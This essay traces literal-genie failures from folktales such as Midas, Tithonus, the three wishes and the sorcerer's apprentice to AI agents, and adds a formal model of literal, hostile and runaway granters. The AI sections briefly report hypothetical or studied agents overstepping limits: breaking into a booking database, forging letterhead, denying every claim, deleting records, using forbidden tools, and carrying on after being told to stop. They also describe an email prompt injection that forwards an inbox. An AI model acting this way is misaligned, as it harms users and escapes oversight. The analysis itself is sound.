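# Literal-genie failures: commands carried out as worded, from folktales to AI agents

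## What is a literal-genie failure?

A literal-genie failure happens when someone or something carries out a command as worded and the result defeats the command's purpose. The name comes from the genies of folktales, and the best-known victims are King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. In a more everyday example, one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes, meaning the water in the cells of an eggplant.

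The exchange comes from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), a book critical of the artificial intelligence of its day. Winograd and Flores argued that people ask a question "for some reason in some background of understanding and purpose", and that a good answer has to fit that background. In *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), John McCarthy defended the approach to AI that the book attacked, which he had helped to found. But he especially liked the refrigerator question, and he granted that some of the book's examples caused trouble for the methods AI researchers had used until then.

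The reply is true, since an eggplant is mostly water, but it is still a bad reply. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, analyzes the case in *purpose of meaning*, a chapter on his site Meaningness, and describes settings in which the same reply would be a good one. Someone in a biochemistry laboratory who wants to store a chemical that degrades with traces of water would be glad to hear about the eggplant, because it gives off a little vapor. Two people lost in the desert who find an eggplant bush growing in a broken refrigerator might squeeze the fruit and drink. Chapman also describes the reverse case, in which a reply is strictly false but still helps. The person answering says yes because there is lemonade, which they figure will do, and the thirsty person gets a drink.

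So truth to the words and service to the purpose can come apart in both directions, and only one of the two is a literal-genie failure. A case counts when it meets three conditions:

1. The granter, meaning whoever or whatever carries out the command, satisfies its words.
2. The result defeats the purpose that the person giving the command had in mind.
3. An ordinary competent person in the granter's place would have understood the request.

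"Words" here must also include lines of code and numerical scores, because people can use either to specify what they want, and a machine can satisfy either one to the letter.

"Purpose" also has to be broad enough to include conditions that nobody stated. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, imagine an AI system that a traveler has told to book a flight. The airline's site shows the flight as sold out, so the system breaks into the booking database and forces a reservation. If the purpose were only "a seat on that flight", this would be a success. But hardly anyone who asks for a flight wants a seat obtained that way, and the unstated conditions are part of what they wanted. The definition covers granters who defeat a purpose through indifference, through malice or by pressing on past every sensible limit.

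Comparison with a competent person separates these failures from ordinary misunderstandings. Schneier, who writes on security, and Raghavan, a computer scientist, give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend will pour a cup from the pot or buy one, and will know without being told not to bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. The friend may well bring hot coffee when you wanted iced, but a reasonable person could make that mistake, so this isn't a literal-genie failure. A competent person doesn't have to guess right every time, since part of competence is knowing when to ask.

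This is the least precise of the three conditions. Schneier and Raghavan take it from the "reasonable person" standard by which people judge one another, and they accept that applying it to a machine requires human judgment. They point out that misunderstandings grow more likely the further apart two people are in age, culture and background, so reasonable people will sometimes disagree about what a request plainly meant. Keeping the condition still seems better than dropping it. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), a later essay by the same pair, defines a genie more loosely, as a creature that grants a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. Regret alone is too broad a test, because people also regret getting things that they asked for clearly and that the granter understood, and in those cases the fault lies with the wish.

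### The parts of a case

Every case, from a folktale to a software incident, has the same six parts: a wisher, the words, the purpose, a granter, the granter's power, and a means of stopping the granter (which may be missing). In one example from *AIs as Modern Genies*, someone tells an insurer's AI system to clear a backlog of claims, and it denies them all. The comparison below sets this case beside the kitchen example, with plausible details filled in.

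| Part | In the kitchen | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wisher | The thirsty person | A claims manager |
| Words | A question about water in the refrigerator | An order to clear the backlog |
| Purpose | Something to drink | A fair decision on each claim, and soon |
| Granter | The person answering | An AI system |
| Power | Speech | The ability to close claims and notify customers |
| Means of stopping it | Asking again, or going to the tap | A person who must approve denials, or who can halt the system and reopen the files |

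The granter's power and the means of stopping it determine how much harm a failure does, but not whether one has occurred. The eggplant reply wastes only a few seconds because the person giving it can only talk. For the same reason, Schneier and Raghavan note, misunderstandings by voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were for years annoying rather than dangerous. The same misunderstanding could do more harm if the assistant had access to a bank account.

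Stopping a granter also takes more than a switch. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, recommends several separate safeguards for AI systems that act on their own: a person's explicit approval before certain actions, a way to interrupt the system partway through, and a way to reverse what it has done. Each covers a gap in the others. Approval helps only if somebody foresaw which actions would need it, and an interruption comes too late for a message that has already gone out. Liu also lists a known risk that a system may carry on after the person in charge has changed their mind.

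### What does not count

Many things that go wrong with a command are not literal-genie failures. The most common is plain incompetence, where the granter fails to do what you said. In Schneier and Raghavan's example, you ask for the third-quarter figures and get the second quarter's. A crash or a frozen screen also counts as incompetence.

Disobedience is different, because the granter may be able to do as it is told. For example, a user might tell an AI system to finish a job without using a certain tool, and the system might use it anyway. Schneier and Raghavan mention research that found AI systems doing this under pressure. The prohibition was part of the command, so the system did not carry out the command as worded.

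An AI system may also follow a command that an outsider has planted. For example, a user asks the system to summarize the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the system complies, it obeys whoever planted the instruction, not the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which Liu describes as untrusted content that enters the material a system is working from and that the system then treats as an instruction. In a literal-genie failure, there is no attacker, and the granter does what the wisher asked.

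The same harmful action can be either disobedience or a literal-genie failure, depending on the instructions. Suppose a system deletes a company's customer records while freeing space on a full disk. This is disobedience if the instructions included a rule against touching those records, but a literal-genie failure if nobody thought to write such a rule because no competent employee would need one. Anyone counting these failures therefore has to know what the instructions contained as well as what the system did.

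### Programs, optimizers and agents

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. The computer has only what the programmer typed to go on, not what the programmer meant. People have long tried to make computers less literal. In a column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls learning to program on a machine with a built-in command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When a command produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would guess what she had intended. The guess was right surprisingly often. But she used DWIM only after seeing an error. In a literal-genie failure, the command runs without an error and does the wrong thing, so nothing would have prompted her to use it.

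An optimizer is a process that searches many possible outcomes for one that scores highest on a stated measure. The person in charge supplies the measure, and the search determines the steps. In much of machine learning, the score is called the reward, and training means letting a system act, scoring its actions, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward may come from a mechanical check, such as whether software passes its tests, or from an estimate of what people would prefer.

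Mitchell's column describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into the furniture. He connected it to a neural network, a kind of program that learns its behavior from feedback, and scored it with a reward for speed and a penalty whenever the front bumper hit something. The Roomba learned to drive backward, which avoided the penalty but didn't stop it from hitting the furniture. All three conditions hold: the robot satisfied the score, the programmer did not get what he wanted, and any person he had asked to vacuum quickly without hitting the chairs would have known what he meant. The failure didn't require any misinterpretation, because the robot was given only the score and not the programmer's intention.

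A language model, such as Claude or GPT, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to take in text and produce text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes a model on its own as having no memory between calls and stopping after it answers one prompt. The model can write a request to run a command or open a web page, but nothing happens until other software acts on that request.

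That other software is the harness, and together with the model it makes an agent. Liu traces the word to the gear that channels an animal's strength in a chosen direction. Usage has not settled. Hugging Face prefers to use "harness" only for the part that calls the model, runs its requests and determines when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. Many engineers call everything around the model the harness, and this wider sense is enough to follow the incidents.

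When a user asks an agent to book a flight, the harness passes the request to the model with a list of available tools, such as a browser and a payment form. The model writes a call to the browser. The harness runs it and returns the contents of the airline's page to the model as text. The model then writes the next call, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness ends the run. If its builders set it up to do so, the harness can pause before any call to ask the user. Otherwise, the user sees nothing until the end.

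An agent may take many steps its user didn't ask for while carrying out a command. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier and Raghavan cite, asked an agent running Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. When he came back, it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to take measurements. The agent found the bug, and the steps he hadn't asked for were merely surprising this time.

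The harness also affects how well an agent works, sometimes greatly. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on a standard set of programming exercises rose from 48.1% to 95.1% once engineers put it in a loop that let it revise its work. The harness affects bad behavior too, so Schneier and Raghavan insist that genie-like conduct comes from the model and harness together. Much of the explanation for what an AI did may be the tools people connected to it and the approvals they didn't require.

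### Two open questions

The first question is what all these failures share. A god, a robot vacuum cleaner and an insurer's AI agent are very different, and one explanation may not cover them all. The common element could be language, which always leaves something unsaid, or whatever carries out the command, or how much power people hand over before checking the result. The likeness may also be mostly superficial, with several distinct problems producing the same kind of story.

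It is also unclear whether capable language models have made the failure rare. In his discussion of the eggplant, Chapman wrote that there is "no algorithm, no general method, for interpretation". Yet current language models usually take a question about water in the refrigerator to be about something to drink, even though no programmer wrote a rule for it. Raghavan and Schneier hold that AI still does not grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. They have proposed a measure, the Genie coefficient, for the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. The same models now act on accounts, files and money as well as answering questions, so even an uncommon misreading can do real damage.

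## What do wish-gone-wrong tales from different cultures warn against?

The American folklorist Stith Thompson put King Midas and the servant who follows orders too literally in separate categories, though their stories seem similar. His *Motif-index of folk-literature* (1955) is a numbered catalog of elements that recur in traditional stories. Midas appears under "absurd short-sightedness", near a man who asks to be free of his stomach and then finds life dull without it, and a camel whose wish for a long neck makes it easy prey for jackals. The fool who is told to clear out a room and throws away all the furniture appears about four hundred numbers later, under "literal fools".

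It makes sense to separate wish tales, in which the fool is the person speaking, from servant tales, in which the fool is the person listening. Most of the wish tales are about rash speech, bad desires, irrevocable promises, or half-learned magic, and have little to do with wording.

### Gods who keep their promises

The best-known ancient version of the Midas story comes from Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem of about AD 8. Midas, king of Phrygia, entertains Silenus, the foster-father of the god Bacchus, for ten days and then brings him home. The grateful god lets him choose a reward, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He tests the gift on a twig, a stone, an apple and other things, and is delighted. But when his servants lay the table, bread hardens in his hand and wine runs into his mouth as liquid gold. Starving, he begs for forgiveness, and Bacchus cancels the gift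 and sends him to wash it off at the source of a river.

Midas has no daughter in Ovid. She comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Golden Touch*, a retelling for children in a book dated 1852, where a kiss from her father turns her to gold. Hawthorne all but admits to making her up. He introduces her as a girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of" and, having no name for her, calls her Marygold. An earlier version with a daughter may have been lost, but Hawthorne's joke depends on readers knowing Midas without one. Hawthorne also gives Midas two chances to reconsider. Before granting the wish, a stranger asks him whether he is quite sure, and then whether he will ever regret it.

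Ovid's story meets the three conditions for a literal-genie failure. Any competent person would have known that Midas meant to go on eating, and asking for a touch that made gold only when he chose would have let him eat. But Ovid faults the wish itself rather than its wording. Bacchus grieves as he grants it because he sees that Midas has chosen something harmful, and the narrator says the king deserved his torment. More than three centuries earlier, Aristotle had used the story in the *Politics* to argue that money can't be true wealth, since a man could have plenty of it and still starve. Delahoyde and Hughes, in a set of teaching notes titled *Ovid Metamorphoses Book XI*, play down the greed and see a man charmed by the look of shiny things. The lingering description of the golden apple and the glistening doorposts supports them. Still, Ovid's Midas rejoices in his wealth while he has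 the gift and detests riches once he has lost it, so it is hard to read the story as unconcerned with money.

Wording matters more in the story of Tithonus. It comes from the Homeric Hymn to Aphrodite, a Greek poem probably from the seventh century BC, which is translated online in Theoi's *Homeric Hymns 5–33*. Eos, the goddess of the dawn, carries off a Trojan named Tithonus and asks Zeus to let him live forever. Zeus agrees, but she has forgotten to ask for youth as well, so Tithonus ages until he can't lift his limbs, and she shuts him in a room where he babbles endlessly. A few lines earlier, the poet describes another Trojan, Ganymede, whom Zeus himself carried off and made "deathless and unageing". So Zeus knew that a lover would want youth along with immortality, but he gave Eos only what she asked for.

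Even so, the poet has another use for the story. As *Tongue-tied Aphrodite*, a study of the hymn, points out, the goddess tells it to her mortal lover Anchises at the end of their single day of love-making. She uses it to explain why she wouldn't want him to live forever on such terms. It's an odd excuse, since Ganymede's case suggests that she could ask for both immortality and eternal youth.

In another of Ovid's tales, Jupiter understands Semele's wish completely, but granting it still kills her. Juno, jealous of their affair, disguises herself as Semele's old nurse and makes her doubt that her lover is really the king of the gods. Semele asks Jupiter for a favor without saying what it is, and he swears by the river Styx, an oath that binds even gods, to grant it. She asks him to come to her as he comes to Juno. He tries to silence her, but he is too late. In Tony Kline's translation,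 he groans because "she cannot un-wish it or he un-swear it". He leaves his worst lightning behind and takes a milder bolt, but it burns her to death anyway.

Wish tales can be read as stories about how words, once spoken, can't be taken back. This reading fits the story of Semele but not that of Midas, because Bacchus withdraws his gift when Midas apologizes. Bacchus had agreed to the wish without swearing an oath, and Ovid seems to treat the oath, rather than the wish, as binding.

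### Three wishes and a sausage

Wishers in folktales often get three wishes, and many waste the first on a sausage. Type 750A in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, the standard list of folktale plots, covers this kind of story. *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002) collects eight tales of this type and others close to it, from India to England.

The French tale is by Charles Perrault, who also wrote the best-known *Cinderella*. It is often dated 1697, but a catalog entry for *Souhaits ridicules*, its French title, lists a fourth edition from 1695. A woodcutter complains that heaven never grants his wishes. Jupiter appears, promises to grant the first three he utters, and advises him to think hard. He and his wife agree to sleep on it, but while drinking by the fire he wishes for a blood sausage, and one comes wriggling out of the hearth. His wife calls him a fool, so he wishes the sausage would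 hang from the end of her nose, and it does. He considers using his last wish to become king, but his wife would then be a queen with a sausage on her nose, so he lets her decide. She chooses to have the sausage removed.

In five of the other tales, a sausage ends up on somebody's nose in much the same way. The benefactors vary more. The Swedish one is a grand lady who has borrowed a brewing pan, and the Hungarian one is a fairy whose golden carriage and four dogs are stuck in the mud. The Estonian couple, Loppi and Lappi, get three full days' notice from their benefactor and are unusually kind to each other during that time, but their wishes still go wrong at supper.

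In the remaining two tales, a man consults his wife about what to wish for. In the Panchatantra, an Indian collection of fables that had reached Persia by the sixth century, a weaver agrees to spare a tree if the spirit living in it grants him a wish. His friend the barber recommends a kingdom. His wife says that kings have endless worries and suggests a second head and another pair of arms, so that he could weave two cloths at once. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a man who has seen the Night of Power, a holy night in Islam, receives three wishes, and his wife tells him to pray for a larger penis.

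| Tale | The wish that does the damage | What comes of it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-headed weaver (India) | A second head and another pair of arms | Neighbors take him for a demon and beat him to death | Wanting the wrong thing |
| The three wishes (*Nights*) | A larger penis, then to be rid of it | He can't sit, stand or move; then he has none; the last wish restores the original | Words fulfilled to excess |
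| The ridiculous wishes (France) | An angry husband wishes the pudding on his wife's nose | The last wish removes it, and they stay poor | Careless speech |
| The sausage (Sweden) | An angry husband does the same | The last wish removes it, and they dance for joy | Careless speech |
| Loppi and Lappi (Estonia) | An angry husband curses his wife | The last wish removes it, and they stay poor | Careless speech |
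| The wishes (Hungary) | A frightened wife, whose husband has upset the pan, wishes the sausage on his nose | The last wish returns it to the pan, and they eat it | Careless speech |
| The woodman's three wishes (England) | An angry wife wishes it on her husband's nose | The last wish removes it | Careless speech |
| The three wishes (England) | An angry wife does the same | The last wish removes it, and they have it for supper | Careless speech |

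Six cases involve careless or angry speech, one involves wanting the wrong thing, and in one the wish comes true to excess. Only in the tale from the *Nights* does the wish go wrong because of how the granter interpreted the words. The wife protests that she never asked for anything so huge, and a competent person would have known she didn't want that. The man's second prayer goes wrong in a similar way. He asks God to rid him of "this thing", meaning the monstrous size, and loses the whole organ.

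The count is rough because Ashliman chose the tales to illustrate foolish wishes, not to sample the world's folklore, and the two English ones are versions of the same tale. Joseph Jacobs, the folklorist who published the later version, took it from an 1851 book on Northamptonshire. A Mr. Nutt then rewrote it and added the wife's willingness to leave the pudding where it is, a detail from other variants.

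The six sausage tales are also hard to classify. The granter understands the words in every tale, and both the sausage and the sausage on the nose arrive as ordered. But the granter fails to see that an angry spouse isn't making a request. Any human guest with the same powers would have let the remark pass, so the wish about the nose arguably counts as a literal-genie failure. Careful phrasing could not have prevented it, though, because the speaker wasn't trying to phrase a wish. Several of the granters do announce the rule beforehand, and the Estonian one even shows some discretion. When Loppi shouts that the Evil One should grab his wife and stick the sausage on her nose, only the part about the sausage comes true.

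### Is the lesson contentment?

Some tellers end the three wishes with a moral about contentment. In the version from Iona and Peter Opie's anthology of fairy tales, retold in Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of ‘The Three Wishes’* (2018), the husband gives up wishing and resolves to be content with the life he and his wife already have. Other tellers drew different lessons from the same plot. According to the University of Colorado's *Souhaits ridicules*, Perrault's moral was that few people can make good use of heaven's gifts. The Hungarian couple decide that quarreling has cost them their cattle, make peace, and in time get the cattle anyway through hard work. The Estonian teller warns that anyone who doesn't seize unexpected luck at once will lose it forever, which is nearly the opposite of contentment. In the *Nights* version, the fault is the wife's lack of wit, and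 in the Panchatantra it lies with a man who can neither think for himself nor listen to his friends. Because the plot varies much less than the morals, people probably passed the story on for the joke.

The German tale of the fisherman and his wife, which the Brothers Grimm printed in 1812, does teach contentment. It opens a collection by Ashliman (2000) of folktales about dissatisfaction and greed. A fisherman who lives with his wife in a piss pot by the sea catches a talking flounder and lets it go. His wife sends him back to ask for a hut, then for a castle, and then to make her king, emperor and pope. She gets each thing as she meant it, but the sea grows darker and rougher with every visit. Finally she asks to be like God, and the flounder puts her back in the piss pot. In a variant about a fisherman named Dudeldee, the fish complains that nothing is good enough for the couple before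 taking everything away. In both versions, the fish understands the wishes correctly and grants them until it loses patience with the couple.

Another family of tales rewards careless wishers. Ashliman (2011), in *The Fool Whose Wishes All Came True*, collected eight of these, including a Danish one about a young man called Lazy Lars. When a frog offers him a wish, Lars asks for as many wishes as there are blades of grass under his hat. A princess later teases him that he needs a boy to push his kettle along, and he snaps back that she should have a boy herself. She gives birth to a boy, though she insists that she is innocent. The meaning of "boy" has shifted from a helper to a son, as it might with a malicious genie. Her father sets her adrift at sea with Lars and the child because of the birth. Yet the teller treats it all as luck, and Lars wishes for land, a castle and a better character,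 and they live happily.

### Helpers that do not stop

Lucian, a Greek-speaking satirist of the second century AD, tells the oldest surviving version of the sorcerer's apprentice in a dialogue about people who love telling lies. A man named Eucrates says he once traveled with an Egyptian magician who could dress a pestle in clothes, speak a spell over it, and send it to fetch water or buy food. Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the spell. The next day, while the magician was out, he told the pestle to carry water. It filled the jar and kept bringing more, even after he ordered it to stop. He chopped it in two with an axe, but then both pieces carried water. The magician came back, turned them into wood again, and disappeared for good.

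Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) keeps nearly all of Lucian's story, but the pestle becomes a broom, and the apprentice has forgotten the stopping word rather than never learned it. Both versions are literal-genie failures because the command lacks a limit that any human servant would supply. Goethe's old sorcerer returns at the end and declares that only the master should call up spirits for his own ends, which supports the usual moral that people shouldn't use a power they haven't mastered. Lucian's version is less solemn. His narrator, Eucrates, is an old man entertaining visitors, and the skeptic who reports the conversation doesn't believe him.

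The Grimms' *Sweet Porridge* (1815) warns people against starting magic they can't stop, even if they have every right to use it. A poor girl has a little pot that cooks and stops at her command. One day, while she is out, her hungry mother starts the pot without knowing the words that stop it. Porridge fills the kitchen, the house and the street, until only one house in the town has none. Then the girl comes home and says the words, but anyone who wants to get back into town has to eat their way through.

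A skipper makes the same mistake in a Norwegian tale about why the sea is salty, which Peter Christen Asbjørnsen and Jørgen Moe published in the nineteenth century. He gets hold of a magic mill, hurries off to sea without asking how to stop it, and orders salt. The ship sinks under the load, and the mill is still grinding on the sea floor. The thirteenth-century Icelandic writer Snorri Sturluson tells an older version in which the mistake isn't due to ignorance. Two enslaved giantesses turn the mill for a sea king named Mysing. At midnight they ask him whether he has enough salt. He tells them to keep grinding, and soon afterward the ship sinks.

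The scenes of runaway obedience in golem stories are modern, though the legend itself is ancient. A golem is a man of clay whom a rabbi brings to life with holy names or letters. In the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and lore that took shape by about AD 500, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who tells him to return to dust when he doesn't answer. The story ends there. In the version that the German scholar Christoph Arnold described in a 1674 letter, the clay servant grows taller every day, and one crushes its maker as it collapses, so the danger is its size rather than how it follows orders.

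Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, the most famous golem maker, died in 1609, but tales linking him to a golem reached print only in the nineteenth century. The scene in which his wife sends the golem for water and it floods the house comes from a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, who passed his work off as an old manuscript. Goethe's story of a broom that fetches water was more than a hundred years old by then, so if one story was based on the other, the golem story was more likely based on Goethe's.

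### Servants who take people at their word

Tales of literal servants are about how instructions are worded. The hero of the Grimms' *Clever Hans* (1812) keeps visiting his sweetheart, Gretel, and bringing home presents. He sticks a needle in a hay wagon and loses it. His mother says he should have put it in his sleeve, so he puts the next present, a knife, in his sleeve. She says a knife belongs in his pocket, so he puts a young goat in his pocket, and it suffocates. Her advice always suits the last present but not the next one. Eventually Gretel comes home with him, and he leads her on a rope and ties her up in the stable. His mother says he should have cast friendly eyes at her. He cuts out the eyes of the calves and sheep and throws them in Gretel's face, which ends the engagement.

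Thompson lists dozens more. A cook told to make "a lentil soup" puts in a single lentil, reasoning that anyone who wanted more should have said so. In an Indian tale, a fool told to sell some cloth for four rupees refuses six. In an Italian one, a fool told to cook a few peas for five people cooks five peas. The next time, he is told to make plenty, so he cooks half a bushel. Correcting him doesn't help much, because he still doesn't know how much people eat.

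Unlike these servants, who are honest fools, Till Eulenspiegel is a wandering trickster, whose adventures a Strasbourg printer published around 1510. When he asks a baker what to bake, the exasperated man says "owls and monkeys", so Eulenspiegel shapes the dough into owls and monkeys, pays for it, and sells them at a profit. When a brewer tells him to boil the hops, he boils the brewer's dog, whose name is Hops. Thompson records nearly the same joke about a foolish bridegroom who is told to put parsley in the soup and throws in his dog, Parsley. Nobody could tell from the result whether the cook was a fool or a rogue, although the difference between indifference and malice matters a good deal to anyone giving orders.

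Goethe remarked that the main jokes in the Eulenspiegel book all depend on Eulenspiegel taking literally what everyone else means figuratively. He does so on purpose, and readers usually side with him. His masters are often short-tempered craftsmen who expect a stranger to know their trade talk, and he punishes them for it. If these stories warn anybody, they warn the person giving the orders.

### How much of this is about wording?

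Better wording would have saved Tithonus, probably Midas, and the man in the *Nights*, but not the weaver, the fisherman's wife or the characters in the tales where a sausage ends up on someone's nose. Semele got her wording from an enemy who wanted her dead. A limit in the original order might have helped with the pestle, the pot and the Norwegian mill, but in each case there was already a way to stop the object, and the person in trouble didn't know it.

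Ancient storytellers sometimes built wish tales on the wording of the wish. Indian ones did so with demons who list everything that may not kill them. Jacobs points to an early parallel to the three wishes in Phaedrus, a Roman writer of fables from the first century AD. Two women give the god Mercury a shabby welcome, and he holds a grudge. He offers each of them a wish and grants it exactly as worded. One, a mother, asks to see her son with a beard as soon as possible, and she gets a bearded baby. The other asks that whatever she touches should follow her. She laughs at the baby until her nose runs, and when she wipes it, her nose follows her hand and stretches to the ground.

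In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), which the mathematician Norbert Wiener later used to warn about machines, an old soldier brings a dried paw from India to the house of a Mr. White. A holy man had put a spell on it to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it will be sorry. White wishes for two hundred pounds to pay off the house. The next day, a visitor from his son's employer tells him that his son has died in the machinery and that the firm will pay two hundred pounds in compensation. Later, White's wife makes him wish their son alive again, and something knocks at the door. Knowing what state the body was in, White uses his last wish before she can draw the bolt, and when the door opens, the road is empty.

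In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", nobody twists the words of White's wish for two hundred pounds. The money comes in full, but as compensation for his son's death in an accident, which White didn't rule out because nobody would think to. A longer wish might have ruled out that particular accident. But the holy man who put the spell on the paw wanted to show that fate rules people's lives, not to teach them to word wishes carefully. Jacobs also leaves open the possibility that the paw did nothing at all, since the soldier says its wishes come true so naturally that a person could put them down to coincidence. White's third wish is the only one that goes right, and Jacobs never gives its wording.

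## How do literal, hostile and runaway execution differ?

The cook who made soup from one lentil, the god Mercury with his grudge and the pestle that carried water all did what their commands required. But the wording left other ways to comply, and each case went wrong for a different reason. The cook's execution was literal, doing the least that counted as soup. Mercury's was hostile, because he looked for whatever would humiliate the two women. The pestle's was runaway, because it kept carrying water. A remedy that works on one of these failures can be useless against another.

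Some notation makes the difference exact. Let W be the set of outcomes that satisfy the words, and let U be the wisher's true valuation, a number for how good each outcome would be for the wisher, all things considered. Granters differ in how they pick from W:

- A literal granter takes the cheapest outcome, meaning the one that needs the least effort.
- A hostile granter takes the outcome with the lowest U.
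- A runaway granter takes the outcome that scores highest on a stated measure.
- A cooperative granter takes the outcome that the wisher most probably meant.

"Cheapest" is a simplification, since an indifferent granter might just as well do the first thing that comes to mind. Either way, U plays no part in its choice. A hostile granter has to know U to aim for the outcome with the lowest U, so it needs the same understanding of the wisher as a cooperative granter but uses it against the wisher.

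### The cleanest house in the street

Suppose the command is "make my house the cleanest in the street", and the granter knows four ways to do it. The stated measure is how much cleaner the house is than the neighbors' houses. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order within each column affects the choices.

| Outcome | U | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clean the house | +5 | 5 | 1 |
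| B. Throw everything out | −20 | 3 | 2 |
| C. Soil the neighbors' houses | −70 | 4 | 3 |
| D. Scour the house with acid | −60 | 9 | 10 |

A cooperative granter cleans the house. The literal granter picks B because throwing things out takes less work than dusting them. The hostile granter picks C, which gives the wisher's neighbors good reason to sue. The runaway granter picks D because no other method comes close to a margin of 10.

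Now the wisher adds some conditions.

| Command | Literal | Hostile | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original wish | B | C | D |
| The same, but don't do B or C | A | D | D |
| The same again, and a margin of 1 is enough | A | D | A |

With B and C gone, the literal granter chooses ordinary cleaning, the cheapest method left. The runaway granter still uses the acid, since it would not have picked B or C anyway. The hostile granter switches to the acid because that is now the worst option available. If the runaway granter is told that a margin of 1 is enough, it switches to cleaning, provided that it then settles for the cheapest result that qualifies. The hostile granter still picks the acid (D), since a margin of 10 is also enough.

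So a ban suits a literal granter and a limit suits a runaway one, but with a hostile granter the wisher has to rule out every harmful outcome. In this example, also banning acid would do that, but a real house has more than four options. It would be safer to give a hostile granter no power, or no command.

A partial remedy can be worse than none. If the wisher forbids only B, the literal granter moves on to the next easiest method, C, and U falls from −20 to −70. If the wisher forbids only D, the runaway granter also switches to C. Only the hostile granter can never be made worse by an extra ban, because it already picks the worst method available. A limit without bans doesn't get the house cleaned either, because it turns the runaway granter into a literal one, which throws out the furniture.

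Telling a machine how much is "enough" may also limit it less than it seems to. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a technology ethics institute, quotes Bostrom's argument that the machine wouldn't stop at a million, because a sensible reasoner never puts the chance of having miscounted at exactly zero. It would keep making paperclips to shrink that chance. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on the book, applies the argument to a goal of only ten paperclips. Even after the machine seems to have made all ten, it always gains more by becoming a little surer than by doing nothing.

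Bostrom also doubts that letting the machine settle for 95% certainty would fix the problem, because it might reach 95% by a method no person would choose. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of so many remote possibilities. But the argument exposes an assumption in the cleaning example, where the limit worked because the granter stopped caring about the margin once it reached 1 and began to save effort. A granter that kept trying to become surer of its margin might still use the acid.

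### Three diagnostic questions

Real cases don't come with a table of values. People usually know the command and the damage, and have to work out the rest. It helps to ask:

1. Would better wording have helped?
2. Would knowing the purpose have helped?
3. Would a limit or a stop have helped?

"Better wording" here means a description of the result that rules out the bad versions. A limit is also expressed in words, but it defines when the granter has done enough, so it belongs with the third question.

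In the lentil soup case, the cook would have made a better dinner if he had been told to make enough soup for the household. Knowing that people were hungry would also have helped, at least if he was an honest fool who wanted to please. A limit would have made no difference, because he had already stopped much too soon. Literal execution usually follows this pattern, but if the cook knew people were hungry and didn't care, explaining the purpose would not have helped. The second question therefore separates ignorance from indifference, which would have produced the same soup.

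A granter is probably hostile when better wording only changes the harm and explaining the wish makes it worse. The mother in the Mercury tale could have asked for her son to grow a beard when he was a man, but a god with a grudge would probably have found some way to spoil that too. Telling him more about her hopes would only have given him more to use against her. Being able to cancel the wish might have saved the other woman's nose, but not if Mercury controlled whether she could.

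Runaway execution produces the right kind of result but doesn't stop. Eucrates wanted water and the pestle brought it, so a more exact description of water wouldn't have helped. Knowing what the water was for would have helped a human servant, but not an enchanted piece of wood. An order for one jarful might have worked, and so would the word for stopping.

The Midas story is harder to classify. Better wording would have let him eat, and stopping the golden touch did save him. Both facts suggest a problem of wording, and Raghavan and Schneier read the story partly that way. They accept that it is about greed, but add that "the gods did not cheat him" and that he couldn't set out all the necessary restrictions in advance.

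However, all three questions assume that the wish was worth granting. Suppose Bacchus had given Midas what he most probably meant, which was gold whenever he liked and ordinary bread at dinner. If Ovid's narrator is right about him, Midas would still have chosen badly, though he would have suffered less. When a wish is mistaken, even the outcome the wisher had in mind has a low U, so even a cooperative granter does harm. Ovid's text allows Midas's wish to be read as mistaken or as merely badly worded. The three questions should therefore come after a more basic one, which is whether the wisher would have been glad to get what they pictured.

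### Dionysus, the golem and perverse instantiation

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan divide AI genies into two types. A Dionysus genie, named after the god Ovid calls Bacchus, takes the request literally and produces a bad result. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might have the phone company change your number. A golem genie does the right thing but causes harm around it. Asked for a ticket to a popular concert, where the seller admits buyers from a virtual waiting room a few at a time, it might rent servers to pose as millions of buyers.

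The Dionysus genie is roughly a literal granter and the golem a runaway one. But Schneier and Raghavan sort cases by whether the damage appears in the result or on the way to it, rather than by how the granter chooses, so some of their examples are hard to place. One Dionysus genie, asked to get a refund for a bad toaster, sends the retailer a legal threat on fake letterhead. The user wanted a refund, and the forgery is damage on the way to it, so this looks more like a golem's work. Another buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee, which is far from the cheapest way to comply. Neither type is hostile, because Schneier and Raghavan assume that the AI is trying to do as the user asks.

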